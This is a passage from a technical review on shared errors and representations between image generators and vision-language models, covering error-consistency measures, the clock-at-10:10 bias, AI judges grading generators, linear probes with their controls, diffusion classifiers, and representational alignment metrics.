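Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ erred independently. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced this use of kappa in *Beyond accuracy* and called it "error consistency". A kappa of 0 means the models share no more errors than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

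Suppose two models are each right on 90% of 1,000 images. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 82% of the images. If they agree on 90% instead, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Each model is wrong on 100 images, and both are wrong on 50 of the same ones, whereas independent errors would overlap on only about 10. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa, for equally accurate models, as the share of answers one model would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if it answered independently the rest of the time.

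The same result can occur without any copying. Suppose 800 of the images are so easy that both models always get them right, and 200 are so blurred that each model guesses independently, with a 50% chance of being right. Each model is right on 900 images on average. Both are right on the 800 easy images and about 50 of the blurred ones, and both are wrong on about another 50. They agree on about 90% of images, and kappa is again 0.44. A positive kappa may therefore show only that some images are harder than others.

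Unequal accuracy also limits kappa. If one model is right 99% of the time and the other 60%, they must disagree on at least 39% of images, and kappa cannot exceed about 0.03 however similar their methods are. If one model is perfect and the other isn't, kappa is always 0. Klein and colleagues add that kappa estimates are noisy, and that even with 400 images a 95% confidence interval can span about 0.2. They recommend publishing these intervals, which many earlier comparisons left out.

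Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer each model gave, so if one model calls a fox a cat and the other calls it a truck, they count as agreeing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects this with a measure called CAPA, which calculates how often two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Two models that give a pair of options probabilities of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) would match about half the time, whereas comparing only their top answers would count them as disagreeing completely.

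### Errors that models share

Geirhos and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with people on silhouettes, line drawings and pictures with misleading textures. The networks' errors were more similar to one another than people's were, but on two of the three kinds of picture they were almost unrelated to people's errors. *LAION-C* (2025) repeated the comparison with newer vision models trained on web-scale data and found kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 with people. Some of the remaining gap may come from the measure, since *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low agreement in the original study to differences in accuracy.

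Language models, which form the larger part of most vision-language models, often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more alike as models improved. Both results fit the idea that models converge on similar representations, but the questions that better models still get wrong may also be the ones with an especially tempting wrong answer.

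A high correlation between errors can be misleading if nobody has subtracted the part due to chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. But two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would also have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would be identical on each question. The models' training data may well overlap, as the paper suggests, but this measure can't isolate the effect of that overlap.

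Vision-language models sometimes make the same errors because they answer without making much use of the picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) blurred regions of images to score how little each model's answers depended on the visual evidence. On three benchmarks, the scores of different models correlated at 0.40 on average, so to some extent models neglect the same pictures. In the three pairs examined in detail, both models were wrong most often where both scored as insensitive. One of these pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, had entirely separate vision encoders. If both models answer that there is a fridge because the question is about a kitchen, their agreement comes from what they learned about kitchens rather than from the picture. Experimenters can check for this by blurring or removing the image and measuring how much of the agreement remains.

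### Clocks at ten past ten

Image generators and vision-language models both favour 10:10, the time advertisers usually set watches to. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 generators for pictures of three clocks without specifying a time, and all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) found the same preference even when prompts requested various times. Among clocks with readable hands, 10:10 appeared on 33.7% of those by Stable Diffusion 3.5, 48.0% by Flux.2 and 47.0% by Google's Nano Banana.

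Vision-language models make a corresponding mistake when they read clocks. The benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) excluded photographs of clocks at 10:10, yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "10:10" for 23.73% of the real clocks. Suppose such a model is shown a clock at 2:35 and writes "a clock at 10:10", and a generator then draws a clock at 10:10 from that caption. If the model reads the new picture, it will write "10:10" again. The two models then agree on a time that is wrong for the original clock.

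If two models each answered "10:10" for a random quarter of clocks, both would give that answer for about 6% of them (0.25 × 0.25). If they guessed evenly among the 720 minutes on a dial, they would match on about 0.14%. The chance baseline must therefore reflect how often each model gives each answer. Cohen's kappa does this when applied to the answers themselves. CAPA assumes that chance errors spread evenly over the wrong options, so it would count much of the agreement this habit produces as agreement beyond chance. Benchmarks can also reduce the problem by showing all times equally often.

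The habit isn't an inability to draw or read other times. Cazzaniga asked 20 current generators for clocks at 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20:

| What the prompt contained | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Positions of the hands in words | 30% | 18% |
| Positions in words and a drawn reference dial | 75% | 2% |

Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5 drew every clock at 10:10 until it received the reference dial, and then got all nine images right. Two OpenAI models, GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst, drew every requested time from text alone. In clock reading, further training with evenly distributed times cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's "10:10" answers to 3.39%. *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (2025) reports that after training on part of a synthetic clock collection, GPT-4o could read new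 clocks from the same collection. Because ordinary retraining removes the 10:10 habit so easily, the habit probably comes from the models' training examples.

Familiarity can also make a model overlook changes to a picture. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) tested vision-language models on famous photographs into which a different person had been inserted. When a model recognised the photograph, its odds of noticing the change were about 35% lower. The benchmark found no comparable effect for altered pictures of general kinds of things, so the result may not carry over to, for example, a dog with five legs. For famous photographs, though, two models could give the same description because both have memorised the original, and comparing their captions would not reveal that neither had described the altered picture.

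### Shared parts and shared captions

Models from different companies can contain the same components. Stable Diffusion and ClipCap, for example, both contain parts of CLIP. Kim and colleagues found a similar overlap in language, where a Llama model that accepts images and a related text-only Llama model gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. These were text questions, so the agreement isn't evidence about vision.

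Testing captioners and retrievers in every combination, with and without CLIP, can separate the effect of shared components from general ability. For example, suppose captions from a CLIP-based captioner lead a CLIP-based retriever to the right image 28% of the time and one that doesn't use CLIP 20% of the time. With captions from a captioner that doesn't use CLIP, the figures are 22% and 24%. The CLIP-based retriever is 8 points better than the other with the first captioner and 2 points worse with the second, so its relative performance changes by 10 points depending on whether the captioner also uses CLIP. Testing only the two CLIP-based systems together wouldn't reveal this effect.

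Training data can connect models in less visible ways. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (Tao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that DALL-E 3, Playground v3 and Qwen-Image were all trained on captions written by other models. A generator trained on one captioner's descriptions may learn that captioner's names for things, omissions and mistakes, such as calling crane flies mosquitoes.

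Tao and colleagues measured how much of a captioner's style carries over into images generated from its captions. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o describe the same 10,000 images, then trained a classifier that identified which model wrote a caption 99.7% of the time. Claude tended to mention lighting, for instance, and Gemini the camera angle. The classifier still did well after another model had paraphrased the captions, so the differences lay partly in what each captioner described. But a second classifier, shown images generated from the captions, identified the captioner at most 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

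This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that many of a captioner's peculiarities do not affect the generated image. However, the generators received these captions only as prompts. Training a generator on millions of captions from one captioner could have a larger effect, especially on which words it associates with which objects. To find out, one could train two copies of a generator on the same images, each with captions from a different captioner, and then test each copy on prompts from both captioners.

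### When a vision-language model grades the pictures

Benchmarks for image generators often use a vision-language model as the judge, so errors that the two models share can inflate the generator's score. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 pictures and 300 of them don't match their prompts. If the judge accepts all 700 correct pictures and 30 of the mismatched ones, the measured success rate will be 73%, close to the true 70%. If the judge tends to miss the same mistakes the generator makes, and accepts 150 of the mismatched pictures, the measured rate will be 85%.

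Studies of models that judge text have found this kind of distortion. Kim and colleagues had each judge mark other models' answers by comparing them with its own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer differs. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

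Models that judge images may not be biased to the same degree, but they too can share a developer with the models they grade, as the Qwen judge did in Tang and colleagues' redrawing test.

The obvious way to check an AI judge is to compare it with people, and the two have not always agreed well. In Bahng and colleagues' comparison, VQAScore agreed with people's ratings only 64.1% of the time, though it is an older judge, and judging overall fit is harder than checking a single fact. Cazzaniga had two current models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, read the hands on every clock in the study. The models put 96.0% of the dials in the same class in the main study and 97.3% in a replication. But they could also agree by misreading the same dials, and a person ruled on only 20 of the 5,385 dials.

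Cazzaniga's procedure makes a shared habit a less likely explanation for the result. The readers had to give the position of each hand, and they didn't know which time the prompt had requested. A preference for 10:10 could still have inflated the count of clocks at 10:10, but it can't explain why both readers reported 2:35 when the prompt had requested 2:35.

*Mandela-Bench* also paired famous photographs with captions that named the wrong famous event, and two commercial models repeated the wrong event in 80.8% and 84.1% of their answers. A judge that sees the prompt next to the picture might similarly accept what the prompt says, so hiding the prompt is generally a sensible precaution. Human checks can be useful even when they are small, such as the one for *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, in which three people independently read 140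 generated clocks. Kim and colleagues recommend checking a judge against known answers separately for each model it marks, since a judge can be reliable for one model and lenient towards another.

### Shared errors as evidence of shared representations

One could object that similar representations would produce shared errors. If two people call a crane fly a mosquito, the natural explanation is that both have a concept of mosquitoes that includes long-legged flies. Matching correct answers are weaker evidence of a shared concept, because the right answer is the same for everyone and models can reach it in many ways. An unusual shared mistake is much less likely to be a coincidence.

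Geirhos and colleagues accept part of this. They argue that systems with the same strategy should make similar errors, but that similar errors are not enough to show a shared strategy, because different methods can produce the same outputs. For example, quicksort and mergesort put a list in the same order by different steps. A lack of shared errors is also weaker evidence about representations than about strategies, since a model may not use everything it represents.

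Shared errors are stronger evidence of shared concepts when other explanations have been ruled out. The models should give the same wrong answer, not just fail on the same images, and should do so more often than the difficulty of the images and the answers each model tends to give would predict. They should have no encoder in common, and neither should have been trained on the other's captions. If two such models still called the same crane flies mosquitoes, and both stopped when an experimenter shortened the insects' legs, it would be reasonable to conclude that both use leg length in the same way. Researchers would still need to examine the models' activations to find out whether they store leg length in a similar form and whether one model could use the other's version.

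## What probes find inside each model

Probes are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers use them to look for information that the model's answers alone can't show. For example, if two models both label a crane fly a mosquito, probes can test whether either model's activations encode the length of the insect's legs.

### How a linear probe works

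Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a vision-language model represents which of two cups is nearer to the camera. She collects 2,000 pictures of two cups and labels each one 1 if the left cup is nearer and 0 if the right cup is. She runs every picture through the model and saves the activations at one layer. The model stays frozen throughout. A linear probe has one weight for each activation, plus a constant, and training changes only these:

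$$\hat p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ the constant, and $\hat p$ the probability that the left cup is nearer. As in CycleReward's loss, $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. For example, with three activations, if $h=(2,-1,0.5)$, $w=(1.5,0.5,-2)$ and $b=-0.5$, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73. If the left cup is nearer, training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat p$ closer to 1. After training on 1,600 of the pictures, the experimenter tests the probe on the other 400. Real layers have thousands of activations, and experimenters usually train a separate probe for each layer.

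The probe succeeds if its accuracy on new pictures is well above what someone could get without the activations. If the left cup is nearer in 70% of the pictures, always answering "left" scores 70%, so a probe that scores 73% has found very little.

The test pictures also have to rule out shortcuts. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to read facts about simple diagrams, such as the colour of the node labelled A. Some early probes scored almost perfectly by reporting whatever colour was in the patch they were reading, without identifying node A. Yoshida and colleagues fixed this by adding diagrams without a node A, for which the right output was "absent". Another precaution is to test on new combinations. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained probes to read a point's position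 from charts that covered every horizontal and vertical coordinate, then tested them on 16 pairs of coordinates that had never occurred together in training.

### Checking that the probe isn't doing the work

A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of activations. Experimenters like this restriction because a larger probe might compute the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Such a probe could learn to estimate depth from a photograph's raw pixels, so its success on a model's activations would not show that the model understands depth.

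Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. They probed ELMo, a language model of the time, for parts of speech, of which their dataset had 45. For the control they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45, so that "cat", for example, might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

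| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned meaningless labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its accuracy of 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo. Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

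An image version of the control could assign "near" or "far" at random to each kind of object. If a probe learned these labels as easily as real depth, it might be predicting real depth from the kind of object, since mountains are usually farther away than cups.

One weakness of control tasks is the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Those labels depend on word identity, which activations usually contain, so low selectivity may mean that word identity is easy to read, not that the probe is too powerful. For example, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads properties by prompting a model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective one tested, although another check in the same paper had suggested the opposite.

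A second control is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. This copy still preserves much of the information in the image, so a probe can often do better than guessing. The difference in the probe's accuracy between the trained and untrained networks measures how much training contributed.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) emphasises that probes can also fail when the information is present. Suppose each image patch's activation is the sum of a code for its colour and a code for its shape. If the probe receives only the average over all patches, a red cube beside a blue ball gives the probe the same input as a blue cube beside a red ball. A probe that reads single patches would distinguish the two images.

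### Information that a model has but doesn't use

None of these controls shows that the model does anything with the property.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. The experimenter changes the activations so that the probe's reading changes, lets the rest of the network run, and checks whether the output changes to match. The experimenter can add a vector to the activations, which is called steering, or replace them with activations from a different picture. A useful control is an equally large change in a random direction, because any big enough disturbance will alter the output somehow.

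A successful intervention shows that later layers respond to the altered activations, but altering them may have put them in a state that never occurs when the model runs normally.

### Depth inside Stable Diffusion

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) used both methods to test whether the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents which parts of a scene are near and which are far. The model was trained only on pictures and captions, without depth measurements.

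They generated 1,000 images and saved the activations at each of the 15 denoising steps. They discarded images that were corrupted, offensive or had no depth, such as black-and-white comics, and those where the labelling software found no main object. That left 617 images, 246 for training and 371 for testing. The labels came from two other networks. TRACER marked the pixels of the most noticeable object, and MiDaS estimated the relative depth of every pixel. For each layer and step, a linear probe used the activations at each position to predict the labels for that part of the image.

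The object probe's score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area where the predicted and labelled regions overlap, divided by the sum of their areas. Two regions of 100 pixels that share 85 score 0.85, and a perfect match scores 1. The score for depth is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is 0 for a perfect match.

| Activations from the last step of | Main object (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (RMSE, lower is better) |
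|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| The same network with random weights | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| The network that compresses and expands images | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The first row averages over layers and the second gives the best result from any layer, so the comparison if anything favours the random network. In the last row, the compression network gave a fair outline of the main object at the end but very little depth. Finding depth in the generator is therefore more surprising than it would be if depth were easy to read from the compressed image that Stable Diffusion works on.

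The layout appeared early, with the object probe scoring 0.84 at the fifth step, compared with 0.15 for the compression network. At that stage the partly denoised picture would look mostly like static to a person, and MiDaS could not estimate the depth of one example, a hotel room, until step 11.

To test whether the generator uses this information, Chen and colleagues moved the outline of the main object to a new place, five times for each test image. They then adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the frozen probe's output showed the object in its new place, and let generation continue with the same prompt and starting noise. The main object in the new image overlapped the target outline with a median Dice of 0.69. The original image scored 0.46 against the same target, because the outlines had moved only part of the way across the picture. Shifting the depth map in the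 same way reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

These comparisons don't include an equally large random change to the activations, but a random change would be unlikely to move the object to a chosen place. It is less certain that the second intervention changed depth itself. Moving a whole depth map also moves the objects in it, so the edit may have worked through a representation of where objects are. Chen and colleagues also inserted a second object and increased its depth. In some examples it became blurrier and smaller, as a distant object should, although they had already shrunk its shape in the target map to keep the perspective consistent.

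Another limitation is that the probes were trained to match labels from MiDaS and TRACER, so any mistakes those networks make regularly would have counted as correct. The experiment also used only images that Stable Diffusion had generated. The model evidently represents depth in the scenes it generates, but the experiment didn't test whether it can estimate depth in images it is given, as a vision-language model has to.

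### Using a generator as a classifier

A diffusion classifier needs no probe. It chooses the caption with which the generator best predicts the noise added to an existing picture:

$$\hat c=\arg\min_{c}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{t_j}\,\lVert \varepsilon_j-\varepsilon_\theta(x_{t_j},t_j,c)\rVert^2$$

The error inside the sum is the same as in the generator's training loss. The classifier averages it over $N$ draws of noise $\varepsilon_j$ at noise levels $t_j$, and the weights $w_{t_j}$ let some levels count more than others. By Bayes' rule, if all the captions are equally likely beforehand, the best choice is the caption that makes the picture most probable, and a low error roughly indicates a high probability.

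In a simplified example, a picture shows a cat to the left of a chair and has only two pixels. The first draw of noise is (1.0, −0.5). With the caption "a cat left of a chair", the generator predicts (0.9, −0.4), for an error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With "a cat right of a chair", it predicts (0.7, −0.4), for an error of 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10. On a second draw, the errors are 0.08 for "left" and 0.06 for "right". With the draws weighted equally, the average error is 0.05 for "left" and 0.08 for "right", so the classifier chooses "left" even though "right" had the lower error on the second draw. Both captions are tested with the same noise so that neither gets an easier draw by chance.

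Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, tried this with three versions of Stable Diffusion on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. They scored five CLIP models on the same pictures and captions. The newest generator, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, was the best of all at positions, but the generators did badly at counting. Some of the results, in percent:

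| Task | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3 Medium | CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (VisMin) | 19 | 13 | 44 | 8–9 |
| Relative position (SPEC) | 30 | 29 | 43 | 28–30 |
| Counting (VisMin) | 36 | 39 | 26 | 31–65 |
| Counting (SPEC) | 20 | 23 | 18 | 25–47 |

Each VisMin item has two pictures and two captions, and a model must choose the right caption for both pictures, so guessing scores 25%. A model that picks the same caption for both always fails, which may explain how CLIP could do worse than guessing on position. The success on position is modest, since on a spatial task with simple rendered shapes, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium chose correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% to 54% for the CLIP models.

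Oddly, the best generator of the three was the worst at counting. Jeong and colleagues suspected that the benchmark pictures looked too different from its own, which tend to be glossy, with objects in the centre. To test this, they built Self-Bench, a set of pictures that the three generators made from prompts such as "three birds". Three people checked each picture, and it counted as correct only if all three approved it. The classifier then had to pick the original prompt from a list, with four options each for counting ("one" to "four") and position.

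The counting results for correct pictures, in percent, change completely when a generator classifies its own work:

| Pictures made by | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3 Medium | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 76 | 49 | 53 | 85 |
| SD 2.0 | 59 | 95 | 57 | 93 |
| SD 3 Medium | 60 | 61 | 91 | 97 |

Tests of position show the same pattern. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 89% on 113 correct pictures that it had generated itself. On the same pictures, its two predecessors scored 30% and 34%, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, scored 33%.

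Jeong and colleagues conclude that diffusion models can understand what they generate. Another possible explanation is that a picture carries traces of its prompt that only its own generator can detect, regardless of how many birds it shows. Jeong and colleagues reply that the classifiers did better on correct pictures than on the full set, so the classifiers can't merely be recovering the prompt. But subtracting the correct pictures from the full set leaves the ones that people rejected, and on those the generators still picked the original counting prompt about 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some rejected pictures were only ambiguous and may have shown the right number. Even so, much of a generator's success on its own pictures may come from recognising the prompt by signs other than the number of objects.

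Like a probe, a diffusion classifier can miss information because of how it reads the model, so the poor results on ordinary pictures are not conclusive either. Light noise leaves so much of the picture visible that the caption hardly matters, and very heavy noise leaves too little of the picture to compare with the caption. Jeong and colleagues used 5% of each benchmark to learn how much weight to give each noise level. On one task, matching colours to objects, this raised Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's score from 63% to 98%. The generator already had the information, but weighting all noise levels equally had hidden it. Gains elsewhere were smaller, such as from 30% to 42% on one test of position.

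### What vision-language models leave out of their answers

When a vision-language model gives a wrong answer, its encoder may have missed something, or its language model may not have used what the encoder supplied.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models' answers with direct readouts from their own vision encoders. The six tasks were largely visual, such as judging depth or finding the point in a second picture that corresponds to a marked point in the first. The answers were far worse than the readouts and often close to chance. Probes at every layer of the language model were about as accurate as the encoder readouts, so the information was not lost before reaching the final layers. Tuning the prompt helped only a little. Retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder or the connection between them. Fu and colleagues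 conclude that the main weakness is the language model's use of visual information.

The vision encoder doesn't always capture the relevant information this well. When Yoshida and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B which way the arrow between two nodes pointed, it was right 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A linear probe could barely read the direction from the vision encoder, where accuracy for facts about pairs of nodes stayed low in every layer. The probe could read it much better from the language model, at the words of the question that named the two nodes. The language model had apparently combined information from several parts of the image and still answered badly. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* also mentions experiments in which versions of LLaVA with differently trained encoders got better at spatial reasoning but still had problems with it, so encoders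 evidently account for some of the failure.

High probe accuracy across a test set doesn't show that the information is present when the model makes a mistake, because most of the probe's successes may come from pictures the model also gets right. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, looked only at mistakes. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in roughly 6,000 photographs. Their probe used the language model's output layer to rank words for each image patch. For a yellow car, it checked whether "yellow" ranked above "red" and "blue" in the patches showing the car. A small classifier combined the results from all the layers, and a second classifier checked whether the model had located the object.

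By this measure, the right evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's mistakes and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since a probe can be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound:

$$\text{share with evidence}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing after added noise})}$$

Both probabilities are for pictures the model got wrong, and the noise covers the object in question. If the probe finds nothing in 16% of these pictures before the noise is added and 70% after, the bound is 1 − 0.16/0.70, or about 77%. The argument assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is absent as when noise partly hides it. The actual bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

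Those figures may still make the language model look worse than it is, because a person had marked the object's location for the probe, whereas the model had to find it from the question. In a follow-up, Veikherman and colleagues increased the model's attention to the marked region. This corrected 25.2% of the mistakes where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it hadn't. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three quarters of the mistakes with evidence remained, so locating the object was only part of the difficulty.

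Expectations also contribute to wrong answers. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and an ostrich edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones, where it usually gave the familiar number. In about half of the cases where it gave the familiar number, a probe on at least one middle layer gave the true number a probability above 50%. For the 7-billion-weight version of the model, the share was 62.5%. Testing many layers makes it more likely that a probe will be right by chance, although the researchers counted only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on new pictures.

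They then ran the smaller model on the ordinary ostrich and, at one layer, replaced the activations at the last word of the prompt with those from the three-legged ostrich. In the early and middle layers, this had almost no effect on the answer. From layer 27 of 36 onward, it clearly shifted the answer towards "three". So the true number seems to be readable well before it influences the answer. Part of the delay may come from the method, since the image patches still showed an ordinary ostrich and later layers could use them to overwrite an early replacement.

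In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the same activations, one to read the true number of objects in a picture and the other to read the number the model was going to answer. Across four models, probes with separate weights for each number usually did well, while a probe that had to express the count as a single weighted sum did not. The true number became readable in earlier layers than the answer, and the two probes relied on largely different directions in the activations. The researchers then steered the models by adding the difference between the true number's direction and the wrong answer's direction, which raised accuracy on all four sets of synthetic pictures, whereas random directions lowered it.

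This shows that the direction can affect the answer. But the experimenters had to know the true number to choose the direction, so the improvement doesn't show that the model could have found it on its own. A more practical test used a probe that predicts mistakes. Asking the model again only when the probe predicted one improved counting by up to 15.6 percentage points, without changing the model's weights.

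These results all come from fairly small models with downloadable weights, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The gap between what a model represents and what it answers may be different in the largest commercial systems. Among the smaller models, a captioner that omits a detail or gets it wrong may well have represented it correctly, but a reconstruction test would still count the detail as lost.

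### Reading the same property from both kinds of model

Probes can recover depth from Stable Diffusion and from the encoders of several vision-language models, which meets a loose version of the shared-information condition. This is weaker evidence of a shared understanding than it may seem, because pictures of the world depend so heavily on depth that representing it would help almost any network trained to draw or describe them.

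The two models may also get depth from different cues. In most photographs, nearer objects stand lower in the frame, look larger and hide parts of what is behind them. One model might rely on height in the frame and the other on which object hides which, and probes on both would succeed as long as the cues agree. Suppose both probes correctly identify the nearer cup in 90% of ordinary scenes, but when the experimenter puts that cup on a high shelf, accuracy falls to 40% for the generator's probe and only to 88% for the captioner's. The models would then have different information about depth, even though both probes do equally well in ordinary scenes.

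Comparing the existing results can't settle this. Chen and colleagues measured the depth of every pixel in pictures the generator had made, using labels from MiDaS, while Fu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about other pictures. A fair comparison would need to keep everything the same except the model.

A probing experiment could start with rendered scenes, because the rendering software provides the true depth, so no third network is needed to label it. The vision-language model would receive each picture without a question. The generator would receive the same picture with some noise added and an empty prompt, since a caption such as "a cup in front of a bowl" would reveal which object is closer. The experimenter would choose the layer and noise level on one set of pictures, from the same number of settings for each model, and report results on another set.

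The probes would also have to match. If one model has 4,000 activations at each position and the other has 1,000, the probe on the larger one has more inputs to learn from, so the experimenter could first compress both sets to the same length. The experimenter would then train both probes on the same pictures and use the same controls: untrained copies of each model, random labels for each kind of object, and combinations of objects and positions left out of training. Probing a third network, trained for something unrelated to captions, would show how much of the result is common to image models in general.

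The experimenter could then check whether the probes fail on the same pictures more often than their accuracies predict. The experimenter could also edit both models' activations to reverse which cup is encoded as nearer, and check whether their outputs change in the same way. The generator should draw the other cup in front, and the captioner should name the other cup as nearer. If only the generator's output changes, both models contain the information, but there is no evidence that the captioner uses it.

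Jeong and colleagues come closest to a paired test, because they scored generators and CLIP on the same pictures and captions. Their results suggest that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is better at positions and the best CLIP models are better at counting. But they compared the models' choices between captions rather than probing their activations. CLIP also can't describe a picture in words, although LLaVA-1.6 uses CLIP's encoder to process images. CLIP could choose poorly about position because it reduces each picture and caption to one embedding and compares them, even if its encoder represents position well. Matched probes on the encoder and the generator would show whether the encoder lacks this information, but not whether the two models arrange it in a similar way.

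## Whether the models arrange concepts in the same way

Two models can encode the same properties and still arrange images differently, as when one separates objects mainly by colour and the other mainly by shape. Measures of representational alignment compare these arrangements using a set of items that both models can process, without labels or a trained probe. If one model takes images and the other takes text, the experimenter gives each image to the first and its caption to the second, and treats the two embeddings as representing the same item.

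### Three measures of alignment

Suppose n items have embeddings $a_1,\dots,a_n$ in one model and $b_1,\dots,b_n$ in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of items in each model and correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}=\rho\big(\{1-\cos(a_i,a_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{1-\cos(b_i,b_j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Here ρ is Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the distances.

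Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from two tables, A and B, with one row per item and one column per activation. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert B^\top A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^\top B\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two arrangements match exactly, apart from rotation and overall size.

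The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of an item's k closest neighbours that the two models have in common:

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\big|$$

$N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the k items closest to item i in the first model, and $N_k^B(i)$ is the corresponding set in the second. If the models were unrelated, the expected score would be k/(n − 1).

As an example, take six items and two models that each place them along a line:

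| | Cat | Fox | Dog | Bus | Truck | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Language model | 0 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 10 |

With k = 1, the cat's nearest neighbour is the fox in the image encoder and the dog in the language model. The nearest neighbours of the fox, the dog and the truck also differ between the models. Only the bus and the car have the same nearest neighbour in both, the truck, so the score is 2/6 = 0.33, against 0.20 by chance. With k = 2, every animal's neighbours are the other two animals and every vehicle's are the other two vehicles in both models, so the score is a perfect 1, against 0.40 by chance.

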